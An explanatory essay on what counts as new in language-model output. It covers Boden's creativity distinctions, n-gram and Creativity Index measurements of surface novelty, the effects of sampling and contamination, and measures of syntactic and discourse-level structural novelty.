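# What Counts as Genuinely New for a Model Trained on the Web

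## What is at issue when a model's output is called new?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text that people have already written, and researchers, writers and philosophers disagree about whether anything it produces is new. Some say models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine pieces of their training text by probability and add nothing to it. Others say models are creative, because they produce poems, arguments and solutions that nobody had written down before. People on both sides can disagree about the same output, often because they mean different things by "new".

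A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining. Engineers collect a large body of text (a corpus), have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and keep adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the actual next token receives a higher probability. A second stage usually follows, outlined in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023). Engineers train the model further on answers that people wrote, fit a separate model to people's rankings of alternative answers, and then tune the language model towards answers that would rank high. The parameters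 stay fixed after this training.

Training corpora are so large that nobody can tell from memory whether a given sentence occurs in them, and only a search can settle it. The Pile, the training text for the Pythia family of research models, contains web pages, books, code and email. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) puts it at 334 billion tokens, including duplicates. For OLMo-2, a later model with openly available training data, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a figure of 4.2 trillion in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. At 250 words a minute and three words to every four tokens, a person reading day and night would need about 1,900 years for the Pile and about 24,000 for the OLMo-2 corpus.

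Memorization is when a model reproduces a stretch of text, word for word or nearly so, because that text was in its training data. Generalization is when a model succeeds on material that was not in its training data by using regularities in the material that was. Compositional generalization is generalizing by combining known parts in new ways. A child who has heard of red teapots and purple coats understands "purple teapot" the first time she hears it, and a model that handles such a phrase when it was not in the training data shows the same ability.

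Outputs do not divide neatly into memorized and generalized ones. A model may reproduce a proverb in the middle of a paragraph that exists nowhere else. A short sentence like "The door was open" must occur in the Pile many times, yet a model with a general command of English could produce it even if trained without any copy of it. So a match in the corpus does not prove memorization. The lack of a match is also weak evidence of generalization, because an exact search will miss a memorized passage if the model changes a single word.

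### Three choices behind the word "new"

Calling something new means comparing it with something else, which requires three choices. The first is the unit being judged, which may be a string of words, a structure, a task or an idea. The second is the reference body the unit is compared with, which may be the training corpus, the probability distribution the model has learned, or everything humans have recorded. The third is the matching rule, which determines when two units count as the same and can range from identical wording to shared abstract structure. A unit *u* is new relative to a reference body *R* under a matching rule *M* if *R* contains no item that *M* counts as the same as *u*. This scheme is a way to organize the dispute, not a finding from the literature, and the parties have not agreed on it.

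By definition, enlarging the reference body or loosening the matching rule can turn new units into old ones but never the reverse. When the rule requires identical wording, longer units are more likely to be new, because a string that contains a new part is itself new. Nearly every full page is therefore new, while almost no single word is. When the reference body is a probability distribution rather than a list of items, novelty is a matter of degree, and a unit is newer the less probable it is.

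Suppose someone trains a small model on nothing but sewing manuals and hospital leaflets, with no Shakespeare in the corpus and nothing that quotes him. The model produces this sentence:

> Sleep darns the holes that worry has worn in the heel of the mind.

The sentence has surface novelty because a search for its exact wording would find nothing in the manuals or the leaflets, and very probably nothing anywhere else. Structural novelty depends on grammatical arrangement, and two sentences match in structure when they put the same kinds of words in the same order. The sentence lacks structural novelty because it matches "Thread closes the holes that wear has left in the elbow of the coat" at every position, and a sewing manual could easily contain that sentence.

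We can also ask whether the idea is new. The manuals explain darning and the leaflets recommend sleep, but no page in this corpus connects the two, so the idea that sleep mends what worry has torn is new to the model. It is not new to humanity, since Macbeth spoke of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" some four centuries ago.

These verdicts do not contradict one another, since each rests on different choices. If the Pile replaced the small corpus, the idea would almost certainly no longer be new to the model, but the wording would be as new as before. Careful readers may also disagree about a single verdict, because whether a darned heel and a knitted sleeve are one idea or two depends on how loose a matching rule they accept.

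### New to one mind, new to everyone

The best-known distinction in this field comes from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) because it is new to her, however many people had it earlier. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) is Newton, whose calculus would be a creative achievement even if Leibniz got there first. An idea is historically creative (H-creative) if, as far as anyone knows, no one else has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but not the other way round. The two notions differ in their reference body, which is one person's past for P-creativity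 and the whole human past for H-creativity.

Boden thinks psychology should care about personal novelty, since the puzzle is how anyone comes up with a thought they never had before. Historians and encyclopedia readers care about historical novelty, which is also hard to establish. Boden (1994) points out in *Precis of The creative mind* that whether a record of an earlier idea survives depends on accidents such as floods, fashions, illnesses and wars, and that historians keep discovering forerunners of famous discoveries.

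Franceschelli and Musolesi apply the distinction to language models. They count a text that is absent from the training set as psychologically novel for the model, and possibly as historically novel too, because developers commonly train on all the data available. The first claim is reasonable but relies on a strict matching rule, and a text absent from the training set may still express a familiar idea. The second claim is weaker, because no corpus contains all the letters, conversations and undigitized books in which an idea may already have appeared.

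Boden's story includes a qualification that applies even more to models than to children. If an adult had been talking around the topic with the girl, coaxing her towards metaphor and mentioning knitting or sleeves, one would hesitate to give her full credit. A user's prompt can play the same part. In an example from Franceschelli and Musolesi, a model writes poems about mathematical theories, but the surprising idea of putting the theories into verse came from the user. The reference body for judging whether an output is new to the model should therefore include the prompt as well as the training corpus.

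They also name B-novelty, for what is new to the beholder. Readers usually judge an output against their own reading, which is tiny compared with a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a model can seem inventive to them even when its material is new to neither the model nor the world. An expert can make the reverse mistake by finding an output stale when few other people have ever come across it.

### Combining, exploring, transforming

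Boden's other distinction, set out in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), is between three ways a new idea can come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, such as a school of painting, a branch of chemistry or the rules of the limerick. The result is something the rules always allowed but nobody had reached. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, a ring was an impossible structure for benzene, and Friedrich von Kekulé could propose one only by changing that assumption.

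The third kind is the most demanding, and it led Boden to a strict view of ordinary novelty. In her 1994 text, she offers a sentence about deckchairs on a mountaintop, some miles from artificial flowers, that probably no one had ever said. She denies that producing this first-time novelty is a creative act, because any competent speaker could have generated the sentence earlier from the same grammar. On this account, radical originality requires an idea that the existing rules could not have generated, so one has to say which rules apply before calling anything original.

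The computer scientist Alan Bundy objected at once to Boden's test in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* (1994). He described how Larry Wos and his co-workers at Argonne National Laboratory used an automated theorem prover to settle open conjectures in mathematics. The program searched by brute force, sometimes through millions of intermediate formulas, and some of the proofs appeared in mathematics journals. By Boden's test these proofs are merely novel, because the prover only generated items from a space that its axioms and rules already defined. But human proofs of open conjectures usually stay within fixed axioms and rules too, and most people would call them creative, especially if other mathematicians had tried and failed. Boden herself admired Dickens's string of adjectives for Scrooge, although ordinary English grammar permits it. Bundy suggested that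 finding something in a large, complicated and little-explored part of a space should count as creative. He added that changing the rules is itself a kind of generation, using rules that operate on rules.

In the 2009 article, Boden keeps the distinction between exploration, which leaves the initial rules alone, and transformation, which changes some of them. But she now grants that the boundary is not sharp, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental, and that is hard to do for a language model, whose rules no one has written down. Franceschelli and Musolesi nevertheless conclude that the training methods of the time rule out transformational creativity and leave at most the other two kinds, because training pushes a model to follow the distribution of existing text. They argue from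 how those models worked and do not test what the models produced. Their argument shows that departures from the familiar should be rare, but not that they cannot happen.

In 2009, Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three types for computers. Programs could combine stored ideas endlessly, but they lacked an adult's rich stock of concepts and a way to keep the interesting combinations and discard the rest. Pretraining on trillions of tokens from the web now supplies much of that stock. Whether a model also selects well is a separate question, which concerns the value of its output more than its novelty.

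### Why "new" is less than "creative"

Psychologists' standard definition of creativity includes value, since it requires a creative product to be both novel and appropriate, where "appropriate" may mean useful, effective or fitting for the task. Kant saw the need for the second condition when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Boden's version has three parts, "new, surprising, and valuable". Saakyan and colleagues turned the standard definition into questions that a reader can answer about a single phrase in a story. They split appropriateness into whether the phrase makes sense by itself and whether it makes sense in context. "He tended at cloud finger" does not make sense by itself, though probably no one had written it before.

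Some philosophers reject the value condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose may still be creative, provided it is new and came about in the right way. Others keep the value condition and add requirements on the process. Berys Gaut argues that a snowflake, though it can be unique and beautiful, is not creative because no agent made it. On that view, a person can consistently accept that a model's poem is new and good but deny that it is creative.

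Maria Kronfeldner requires originality in the special sense that the producer must not have copied. She argues that this is why Newton would deserve credit for the calculus even if Leibniz had invented it first. Scholars study a historical figure's letters and library to find out what that person had read. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its training corpus, but outsiders cannot search the corpora of closed models such as GPT-5.

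## Is wording that has never appeared before new?

Surface novelty is the easiest kind to establish for a model whose training corpus is open. A program looks up each n-gram of the output, a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, in the corpus, and nobody has to judge meaning or quality. Still, the two studies that compared models with human writers this way reached opposite results on who writes the more novel text. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers generated the models' text and which human text they compared it with.

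### Counting unseen n-grams

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* explains n-gram novelty with a toy corpus, `hello$world$`, in which each character is a token and the dollar sign marks the end of a document. If a model produces the string `lloyd`, the string's novelty at length *n* is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus.

| *n* | n-grams in `lloyd` | Absent from the corpus | Novelty |
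|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 1/5 |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 2/4 |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 2/3 |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | lloy, loyd | 2/2 |

The same five letters are 20% novel or 100% novel depending on *n*, the length of the sequences being checked, so a novelty figure means little without *n*. Researchers usually plot novelty across a range of lengths.

A program does not need to look up every n-gram separately. It is enough to find, for each position, the longest run ending there that occurs in the corpus. For `lloyd` these runs have lengths 1 (l), 2 (ll), 3 (llo), 0 (nothing, since y is absent) and 1 (d). Their mean is 1.4 and their maximum is 3, and a high value of either is a sign of copying. The novelty curve follows from the same numbers. If *s*(*n*) is the number of positions whose longest run is shorter than *n*, and |*Q*| is the length of the string, then

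> novelty(*n*) = (*s*(*n*) − (*n* − 1)) / (|*Q*| − (*n* − 1))

For *n* = 3, four of the five positions have a longest run shorter than three. No 3-gram can end at the first two positions, so the formula subtracts them from both counts and gives (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3, as in the table.

The tool Rusty-DAWG makes this practical for a real corpus. It builds an index of every string in the corpus, then reads the output one token at a time, extending the current match as long as it can and falling back to a shorter one when it can't. The time this takes depends on the length of the output, not the size of the corpus. The index needs about 29 bytes of memory for every token of corpus, or nearly ten terabytes for the Pile, so the researchers had to split it into 30 parts.

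People often repeat one another's short phrases, so a model's novelty rate alone does not show whether it copies. Judging that requires a human baseline, which is the rate for comparable human text measured the same way.

### Models against human writers

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) used RAVEN, a set of tests that also covers sentence structure, to make the first such comparison. They tested three models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each model wrote continuations of about 1,000 words for 1,000 passages, which came from the same source as its training text but had been kept out of training. The human baseline was the original continuation of each passage.

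The models produced fewer novel short sequences than people did. Among the Wikipedia models, 2–3% of two-word sequences were novel, against 6% for the human text, and 17–22% of three-word sequences, against 31%. At lengths above six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. But GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words, and all three Wikipedia models generated the same 100-word sequence, which occurs 56 times in their training text. It came from the site's 159 formulaic articles on individual years of the Boat Race, the rowing contest. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models copy at length mainly what the training text repeats, and the long copied passages were indeed far more frequent there than passages picked at random.

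The Rusty-DAWG study found the opposite pattern in 2024. Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. Its text had a slightly higher share of novel sequences than human writing at lengths up to four tokens, and a lower share at longer lengths. About 8% of its two-token sequences were novel, against 5% for human writing. At ten tokens, the figures were 93% for the model and 98% for people, and at 100 tokens they were 99% and 100%.

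The researchers first took their human text from the Pile's own validation set, the portion that its makers had held out. Of these documents, 2.4% occurred in full in the training portion, and a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with it. To see whether this could happen by chance, the researchers assumed that most tokens in ordinary prose carry at least 1.8 bits of unpredictability. On that assumption, almost every sequence of 23 or more tokens should be new, but the validation text fell well short of this. The likely cause is contamination, which means that the training data contains material a test assumes is absent. The web holds many copies of the same document, so one can end up in the training set and another in the validation set. The researchers therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date, and these stayed within the expected range.

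The same Pythia-12B output looks more novel than human writing at every length when the baseline is the contaminated validation text, but less novel at every length above four tokens when the baseline is the later text. RAVEN also used held-out text as its baseline, and a held-out article about one Boat Race probably shares long sequences with the training articles about other Boat Races. That overlap may have made the human writers look less novel in long sequences than they were.

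The short-range results conflict as well, and the Rusty-DAWG paper suggests that the larger model and corpus may explain this. The sampling procedure may also explain it. In RAVEN, the models chose only among the 40 most probable next words, while the main figures for Pythia come from unrestricted sampling. Restricting Pythia's choices too brought its novelty below the human baseline at short lengths as well as long ones, which is closer to what RAVEN found.

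### How the sampling procedure changes the score

The method for choosing the next token can change a novelty score more than switching models does. Engineers can limit the choice to the *k* most probable tokens (top-*k*), or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p* (top-*p*). They can also change the temperature. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one. In the Rusty-DAWG study of Pythia-12B, 93% of ten-token sequences were novel under ordinary sampling, 71% at temperature 0.5 and 69% at temperature 0. Beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, reduced novelty much more. With eight candidates, the model wrote a document that contained a run of 408 tokens from the training corpus, and hardly any of its sequences were novel, even at a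 length of 100 tokens.

The same study offers an explanation. On held-out text, Pythia-12B predicted a token considerably better when that token completed a sequence from the training corpus. For sequences longer than ten tokens, its prediction error was about half as large as for completions absent from the corpus. Familiar sequences may be easier to predict for other reasons, so the comparison does not isolate memory. But it fits the pattern, since the model gives extra weight to continuations it saw in training. Ordinary sampling still leaves plenty of probability for other continuations, whereas cutting off the less probable tokens removes mostly unfamiliar ones.

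The text Pythia copied was often of little interest, such as lines a human programmer would also paste in. One 64-token run was the opening of a standard software licence, which occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Another was a list of file names from Linux sound drivers, which occurs 213,000 times.

A high novelty score can be just as uninformative. The string "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" is worthless, yet it is a novel four-word sequence relative to Dolma, a corpus of some three trillion tokens. McCoy and colleagues tried twelve ways of generating text and found that every change that raised novelty also lowered quality, which they estimated by how predictable the text was to another model. That estimate is crude, because dull repetition is predictable too, but the result is what one would expect, since random typing produces almost entirely new wording.

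### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, changed what the measure counts. They ask how much of a text one could assemble from snippets that are already on the web. For a minimum length *L*, a word counts as unique if it lies in no run of *L* or more words that the reference corpus also contains. The *L*-uniqueness of a text *x* with |*x*| words is the share of such words:

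> uniq(*x*, *L*) = (words of *x* that lie in no matching n-gram with *n* ≥ *L*) / |*x*|

The Creativity Index adds these shares up over a range of lengths:

> CI(*x*) = uniq(*x*, *a*) + uniq(*x*, *a* + 1) + … + uniq(*x*, *b*)

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, give the standard range for *L* as 5 to 12 words. The toy example shows how *L*-uniqueness differs from n-gram novelty. With the letters of `lloyd` as words and *L* = 3, the first three letters form "llo", which occurs in the corpus. Only y and d are unique, so the 3-uniqueness is 2/5. The 3-gram novelty was 2/3, because it counts sequences and two of the three were new. At *L* = 4 nothing matches, so the uniqueness is 5/5.

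DJ Search starts at the first word of a text and lengthens the run until the corpus no longer contains it. In a toy example where letters stand in for words, it finds "l", "ll" and "llo" and fails at "lloy". It then moves the starting point one step to the right. Since "llo" occurs, "lo" must occur too, so the search can go straight to "loy". Neither end of the run moves backwards, so a text of 1,000 words needs at most 2,000 lookups, although it contains about half a million n-grams. If a lookup finds no exact match, the method can also search for paraphrases. It takes the web documents most similar to the text and compares snippets from them with snippets of the text, measuring how far apart their words are in meaning. Lu and colleagues report both the exact version and the one that allows paraphrases.

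One study compared novels, poems and speeches by human authors with texts from five models of the time, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. Each model received the opening sentence of a human text and wrote several paragraphs. The study then scored each text by how much of its wording did not appear in RedPajama, a corpus of 900 million web documents. When only exact matches counted, the human authors scored 52.2% higher than the models on novels, 31.1% higher on poems and 115.3% higher on speeches, an average of 66.2%. Prompts that told ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference. When paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap on novels grew to 102.5%, which suggests that some of the models' unusual wording was a rephrasing of existing text. The human authors were published writers and famous speakers, so the figures do not describe the average person.

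RedPajama was not a suitable reference corpus for GPT-4, which had trained on newer text and private data. Lu and colleagues instead had three other models write continuations of 150,000 web sentences and used those as the text to search. Human authors scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But this search measures how much GPT-4's writing resembles that of other models. If models with similar training write alike, human text will look more novel in this comparison regardless of how much GPT-4 reused from its own training data.

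### Does the reference corpus favour the human authors?

Hemingway's novels are on the web, so a plain search would find every sentence of them and his score would drop to zero. In the main comparison, Lu and colleagues therefore took each human text older than the corpus and removed all documents that copy, quote or cite it, but they removed nothing for the models.

The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since a later copy of Hemingway is no evidence that Hemingway copied anyone. But a shared passage does not show who copied whom. If a speaker quotes an older speech and the filter removes a page because it contains the same words, the speaker gets credit for borrowed wording. The adjustment is also biased in the other direction, because phrases that passed from a famous book into everyday writing count against the book that coined them if later writers did not quote it openly.

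The published figures allow a rough estimate of the filter's effect on fiction. Classic literature scored 13.8% higher than books from 2023, which had little time to leave copies on the web. If the filter inflated the entire human score for novels by that much, correcting for it would cut the human lead from 52.2% to about 34%, so the filter probably does not explain most of the gap. This estimate does not apply to speeches, where quotation is common and the reported lead is largest. A cleaner test would use only human texts from after the corpus was collected, as the Rusty-DAWG study did.

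Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* by leaving well-known films out of their human plot summaries, which they say probably raised the human scores. They also found that the size of the gap depends heavily on the range of *L*. With one reference corpus and *L* fixed at five words, human plots scored 0.48 and model plots 0.26 (this team averages the uniqueness values instead of adding them). With a range of 5 to 11 words, the scores for the same texts were 0.87 and 0.78, so the human lead shrank from about 85% to about 12%. Long sequences are nearly always unique whether a person or a model wrote them, so including longer lengths dilutes the difference.

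The same team tested whether the index separates creative from uncreative work of other kinds. Unconventional solutions to practical problems, such as using a household object for something it was not made for, scored 0.76, and conventional solutions scored 0.75. Introductions to accepted and rejected papers submitted to a machine-learning conference both scored 0.71. Acceptance is a doubtful measure of originality, but the problem-solving result is harder to dismiss. The index can miss an original solution when it is described in ordinary words.

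The index did separate human plots from model plots, where the team had simply labelled the human ones creative and the model ones uncreative. It is generally good at making that distinction. When Lu, Sclar and colleagues used it to detect machine-written text, it beat the strongest detector trained for the purpose in five of six domains. A measure may distinguish human from machine writing by habits of phrasing without measuring the quality of the ideas.

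### Bigger models and further training

Studies disagree on whether novelty falls or rises as models grow. In the Rusty-DAWG study, larger Pythia models produced fewer novel n-grams at every length. The average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 6.2 for the largest. The human baseline was 4.7, so by this measure the three smallest models copied less than people do, although models of that size often write incoherent text. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found no clear effect of size, and the Creativity Index study found no consistent one.

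The findings on post-training, the second stage that tunes a model to people's preferences, conflict as well. Lu, Sclar and colleagues compared three models before and after it and found that the Creativity Index fell by 30.1% on average. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, report that both larger size and post-training make output more novel. Their score combines originality *o*, the share of unseen n-grams, with quality *q*, a grade from another language model rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They take the harmonic mean of the two:

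> novelty = 2*oq* / (*o* + *q*)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so neither nonsense nor a well-chosen copy can score well. The grades correlated moderately with human grades (0.53 to 0.62).

| Study | What counts as novel | Reference body | Larger models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Unseen n-grams | The model's training text and the text so far | No clear effect | Not tested |
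| Rusty-DAWG study | Unseen n-grams | The model's training text | Less novel | Not tested |
| Lu, Sclar and colleagues | Words outside any matching run | A separate web corpus | No consistent effect | Less novel |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Unseen n-grams combined with quality | The model's training and post-training text | More novel | More novel |

The quality term explains much of the result for size. Padmakumar and colleagues gave models the first line of a children's story and asked for the rest. The one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2, produced almost the same share of unseen five-word sequences, 0.376 and 0.374, but their quality grades were 0.614 and 0.766. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, and the gain comes entirely from quality. On a second task,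 writing a single line of poetry to instructions, the larger OLMo gained in originality but not in quality.

Quality cannot explain the conflicting results on post-training, because the share of unseen sequences rose even when measured alone, from 0.374 to 0.422 for the stories and from 0.413 to 0.705 for the lines of poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference corpus may be responsible, since they searched OLMo's own training data and the Creativity Index relies on general web text. If so, a larger web corpus cannot simply be the reason, because RedPajama has about 1.4 trillion tokens by the count of Tutone and colleagues, roughly half as many as Dolma, OLMo's training data. The tasks also differed, since the Creativity Index study asked for several paragraphs of a novel, a poem or a speech, while Padmakumar and colleagues asked for short answers to instructions, a format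 that post-training directly teaches. Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one model before and after post-training, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The matching rule matters here too. When Lu, Sclar and colleagues counted paraphrases as matches, the drop after post-training was 8.9%, compared with 30.1% when they counted only exact wording. So the tuned models mostly lost variety of phrasing. The researchers speculate that tuning pushes models towards a style that human raters like.

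Padmakumar and colleagues also varied the temperature of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo from 0.5 to 2.0. Their combined score rose at first, as the wording became less familiar, and then fell as the text broke down. The best setting differed from task to task. Asking for novelty in the prompt also made the wording slightly more original and the quality slightly lower.

### Does unseen wording strike readers as creative?

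Tutone and colleagues compared automatic measures with the opinions of ordinary readers. They collected 100 stories by members of a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a blind test, 115 people rated stories on creativity and ten related qualities. The Creativity Index barely correlated with the creativity ratings (0.07), and its correlation with the other qualities was no higher than 0.11. The readers rated the human and model stories about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5.

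The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average, and noise in the ratings can hide a real relationship. Nine in ten raters were also native Italian speakers, and the site offered every story in both Italian and English. Raters who read the Italian translation did not see the English wording that the index measures.

Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem. Tutone and colleagues had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rate the same stories with the authorship hidden. It gave every model-written story full marks for creativity and rated the human ones lower. The human readers did not favor the model-written stories.

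Saakyan and colleagues made the closest study of wording itself. They had 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half by models that worked from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged individual expressions, most no longer than a clause. An expression counted as creative only if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck the writer judging it as novel. The writers made 8,618 such annotations.

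Saakyan and colleagues measured novelty by estimating how probable each word was, given the longest stretch of preceding words that the training corpus contains. They did not use the share of unseen n-grams. If a stretch occurs 200 times and the next word follows it in 10 of those cases, the word has a probability of 0.05. They combined the probabilities into a score called perplexity, which is high when a phrase's words are unlikely given the corpus. Perplexity measures novelty by degree, whereas the other methods only record whether each sequence appears in the corpus.

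The score did predict the writers' judgments, with an increase of one standard deviation nearly doubling the odds that an expression counted as creative. But among the annotations of expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, about 91% were not creative. The writers found only 7% of all annotated expressions novel, so even a good measure would have picked out mostly uncreative ones. Unusual wording is therefore a poor test for creativity in any single case, though this is compatible with a real statistical link between the two.

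The link also differed between people and models. In the *New Yorker* passages, expressions with rarer wording fitted their context as well as the others. In text by OLMo-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty lowered the odds of a good fit by about 38%. The drop was weaker for the older, smaller OLMo. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, on five passages each, found a drop in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for those two models as for people. One of GPT-5's unsuccessful expressions described a character whose whisper "embarrassed the chairs".

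Some expressions that the writers called creative used only familiar words. An annotator praised one from a human story, "Even when you're here, you're not here", for showing how far the narrator had drifted from his partner. A quarter of the creative expressions were below average in n-gram novelty, and 8% were in the lowest quarter.

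## When is the structure of a text new?

A text can use new wording in an old structure. The sentence about sleep darning holes had the same grammar as a sentence about a coat, although the two had few nouns or verbs in common. To detect such repetition, researchers convert each text into a description that omits most or all of its words, then look for matching descriptions. How much of a text counts as new depends on what they omit.

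### Sentences without their words

RAVEN uses four such descriptions, illustrated here with "The nurse folded the blanket". Its part-of-speech sequence is determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, which it shares with "A dog chased the van". Its parse tree without the words also records how the words group into phrases, with "the blanket" forming a unit that joins the verb to form a larger one. A dependency arc keeps two words and the grammatical link between them, such as "nurse" as the subject of "folded". A dependency role keeps the link but only one of the words, such as "nurse" as the subject of any verb.

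McCoy and colleagues ran automatic parsers over the models' output and the training text, then counted how much of the output had no match in training. Parsers make mistakes, especially on unusual sentences, which are the most likely to count as new. The researchers therefore checked the apparently new items by hand and published figures for only four of the seven measures they tried. Among the Wikipedia models, the LSTM carries a running memory from word to word, the Transformer uses earlier words directly, and Transformer-XL does both.

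| What is compared | Human, Wikipedia | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer-XL | Human, web | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech sequence | 75% | 77% | 75% | 74% | 59% | 62% |
| Parse tree | 76% | 78% | 75% | 74% | 61% | 64% |
| Dependency arc | 13% | 7% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Dependency role | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

Each figure is the share of items that never occurred before. Nearly two thirds of GPT-2's sentences have a parse tree that no training sentence has, so the model is not just putting new words into memorized sentence frames. But people produce new trees at almost the same rate, probably because sentences are long. A 25-word sentence can branch in so many ways that few sentences share a whole tree. The size of the corpus probably matters too. Human web text has a smaller share of new trees than human Wikipedia text, and GPT-2's training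 corpus is about 75 times the size of the Wikipedia one, so it contains many more trees to match.

The models differ more from people in single links between words. Only 3% of GPT-2's dependency arcs are new, against 5% for human web text, and the Wikipedia models also fall well below their baseline. The models build new sentences mostly from pairs of words they have already seen linked, which resembles RAVEN's result for short n-grams. RAVEN's restricted sampling may explain part of the gap.

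### Novelty and diversity

RAVEN measures novelty, which is how much a model's text differs from what came before it, mainly the training text. Diversity is how much the model's texts differ from one another. McCoy and colleagues point out that neither implies the other. A model that recited a different training sentence each time would be diverse but not novel, and a model that kept repeating one new sentence would be novel but not diverse.

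Most of the later work on structure measures diversity, which researchers can do for closed models without access to their training data. But low diversity does not show that a model copied anything.

### Syntactic templates

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur across many texts from one source. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a" but fit the same template.

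The researchers had nine models summarize film reviews, news articles and medical evidence, using 500 items of each kind. They counted the summaries that contained at least one common template of six words. For film reviews, between 89% and 99.6% of a model's summaries contained one, depending on the model, compared with 46% of summaries by people. For news, the range was 83% to 97%, compared with 36% for people. In medicine, 83% of the summaries by people contained one, because the genre is formulaic, and three models scored lower.

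These shares exaggerate the difference, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. People wrote the original news articles, and 98% of those contained a template. Dividing the number of templates by the number of words corrects for length. On film reviews, GPT-4o and OLMo then use 0.041 templates per word and people use 0.040. On news, the models still use templates about two to three times as often as people do.

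Between 96% and 98% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template, whether the model always picked the most probable token or sampled freely. But sampling had a large effect on the novelty of Pythia's wording, so a setting that varies a model's words may not change its sentence patterns.

Shaib and colleagues could also search OLMo's training data. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word part-of-speech sequences in a sample of ten billion tokens and found 75% of OLMo's templates on the list, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. (The abstract gives 76% and 35%, and says the second figure is for human-written text.) The test shows that OLMo's templates tend to be common patterns, but it cannot show that the remaining quarter are new, because a sequence missing from the list may still occur in the corpus.

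The same team found a more direct case of old structure with new wording. They gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of passages that occur often in its training data and compared its continuation with the original. The wording matched exactly in 5.3% of cases and the part-of-speech sequence in 6.4%. Some of the continuations that matched only in part-of-speech sequence were near-copies with synonyms. For example, OLMo wrote "could veer into the quarters of annoyance" where the original had "may veer into the quartiers of irritation".

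### Texts as answers to questions

Two texts can also move from one point to the next in similar ways, even if their sentences differ. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu et al., 2025) measures this similarity using a linguistic theory in which a text progresses by answering a series of unstated questions. For example, obituaries of two different people might both answer "What was this person known for?" and then "How did they begin?"

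To compare two documents, the method has GPT-4o divide each into segments, strip out names and details, and write one or two general questions that each segment answers. GPT-4o then looks for the sentences in the other document that answer them. The similarity from a segment *S* of one document to a segment *T* of the other is

> sim(*S* → *T*) = average, over the questions of *S*, of (answering sentences in *T*) / (answering sentences in the whole other document)

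Suppose *S* has one question, four sentences of the other document answer it, and three of them are in *T*. The similarity from *S* to *T* is then 0.75. The final score is the harmonic mean of the similarities in the two directions, so if the similarity from *T* to *S* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. Two segments match if the similarities in both directions exceed a threshold.

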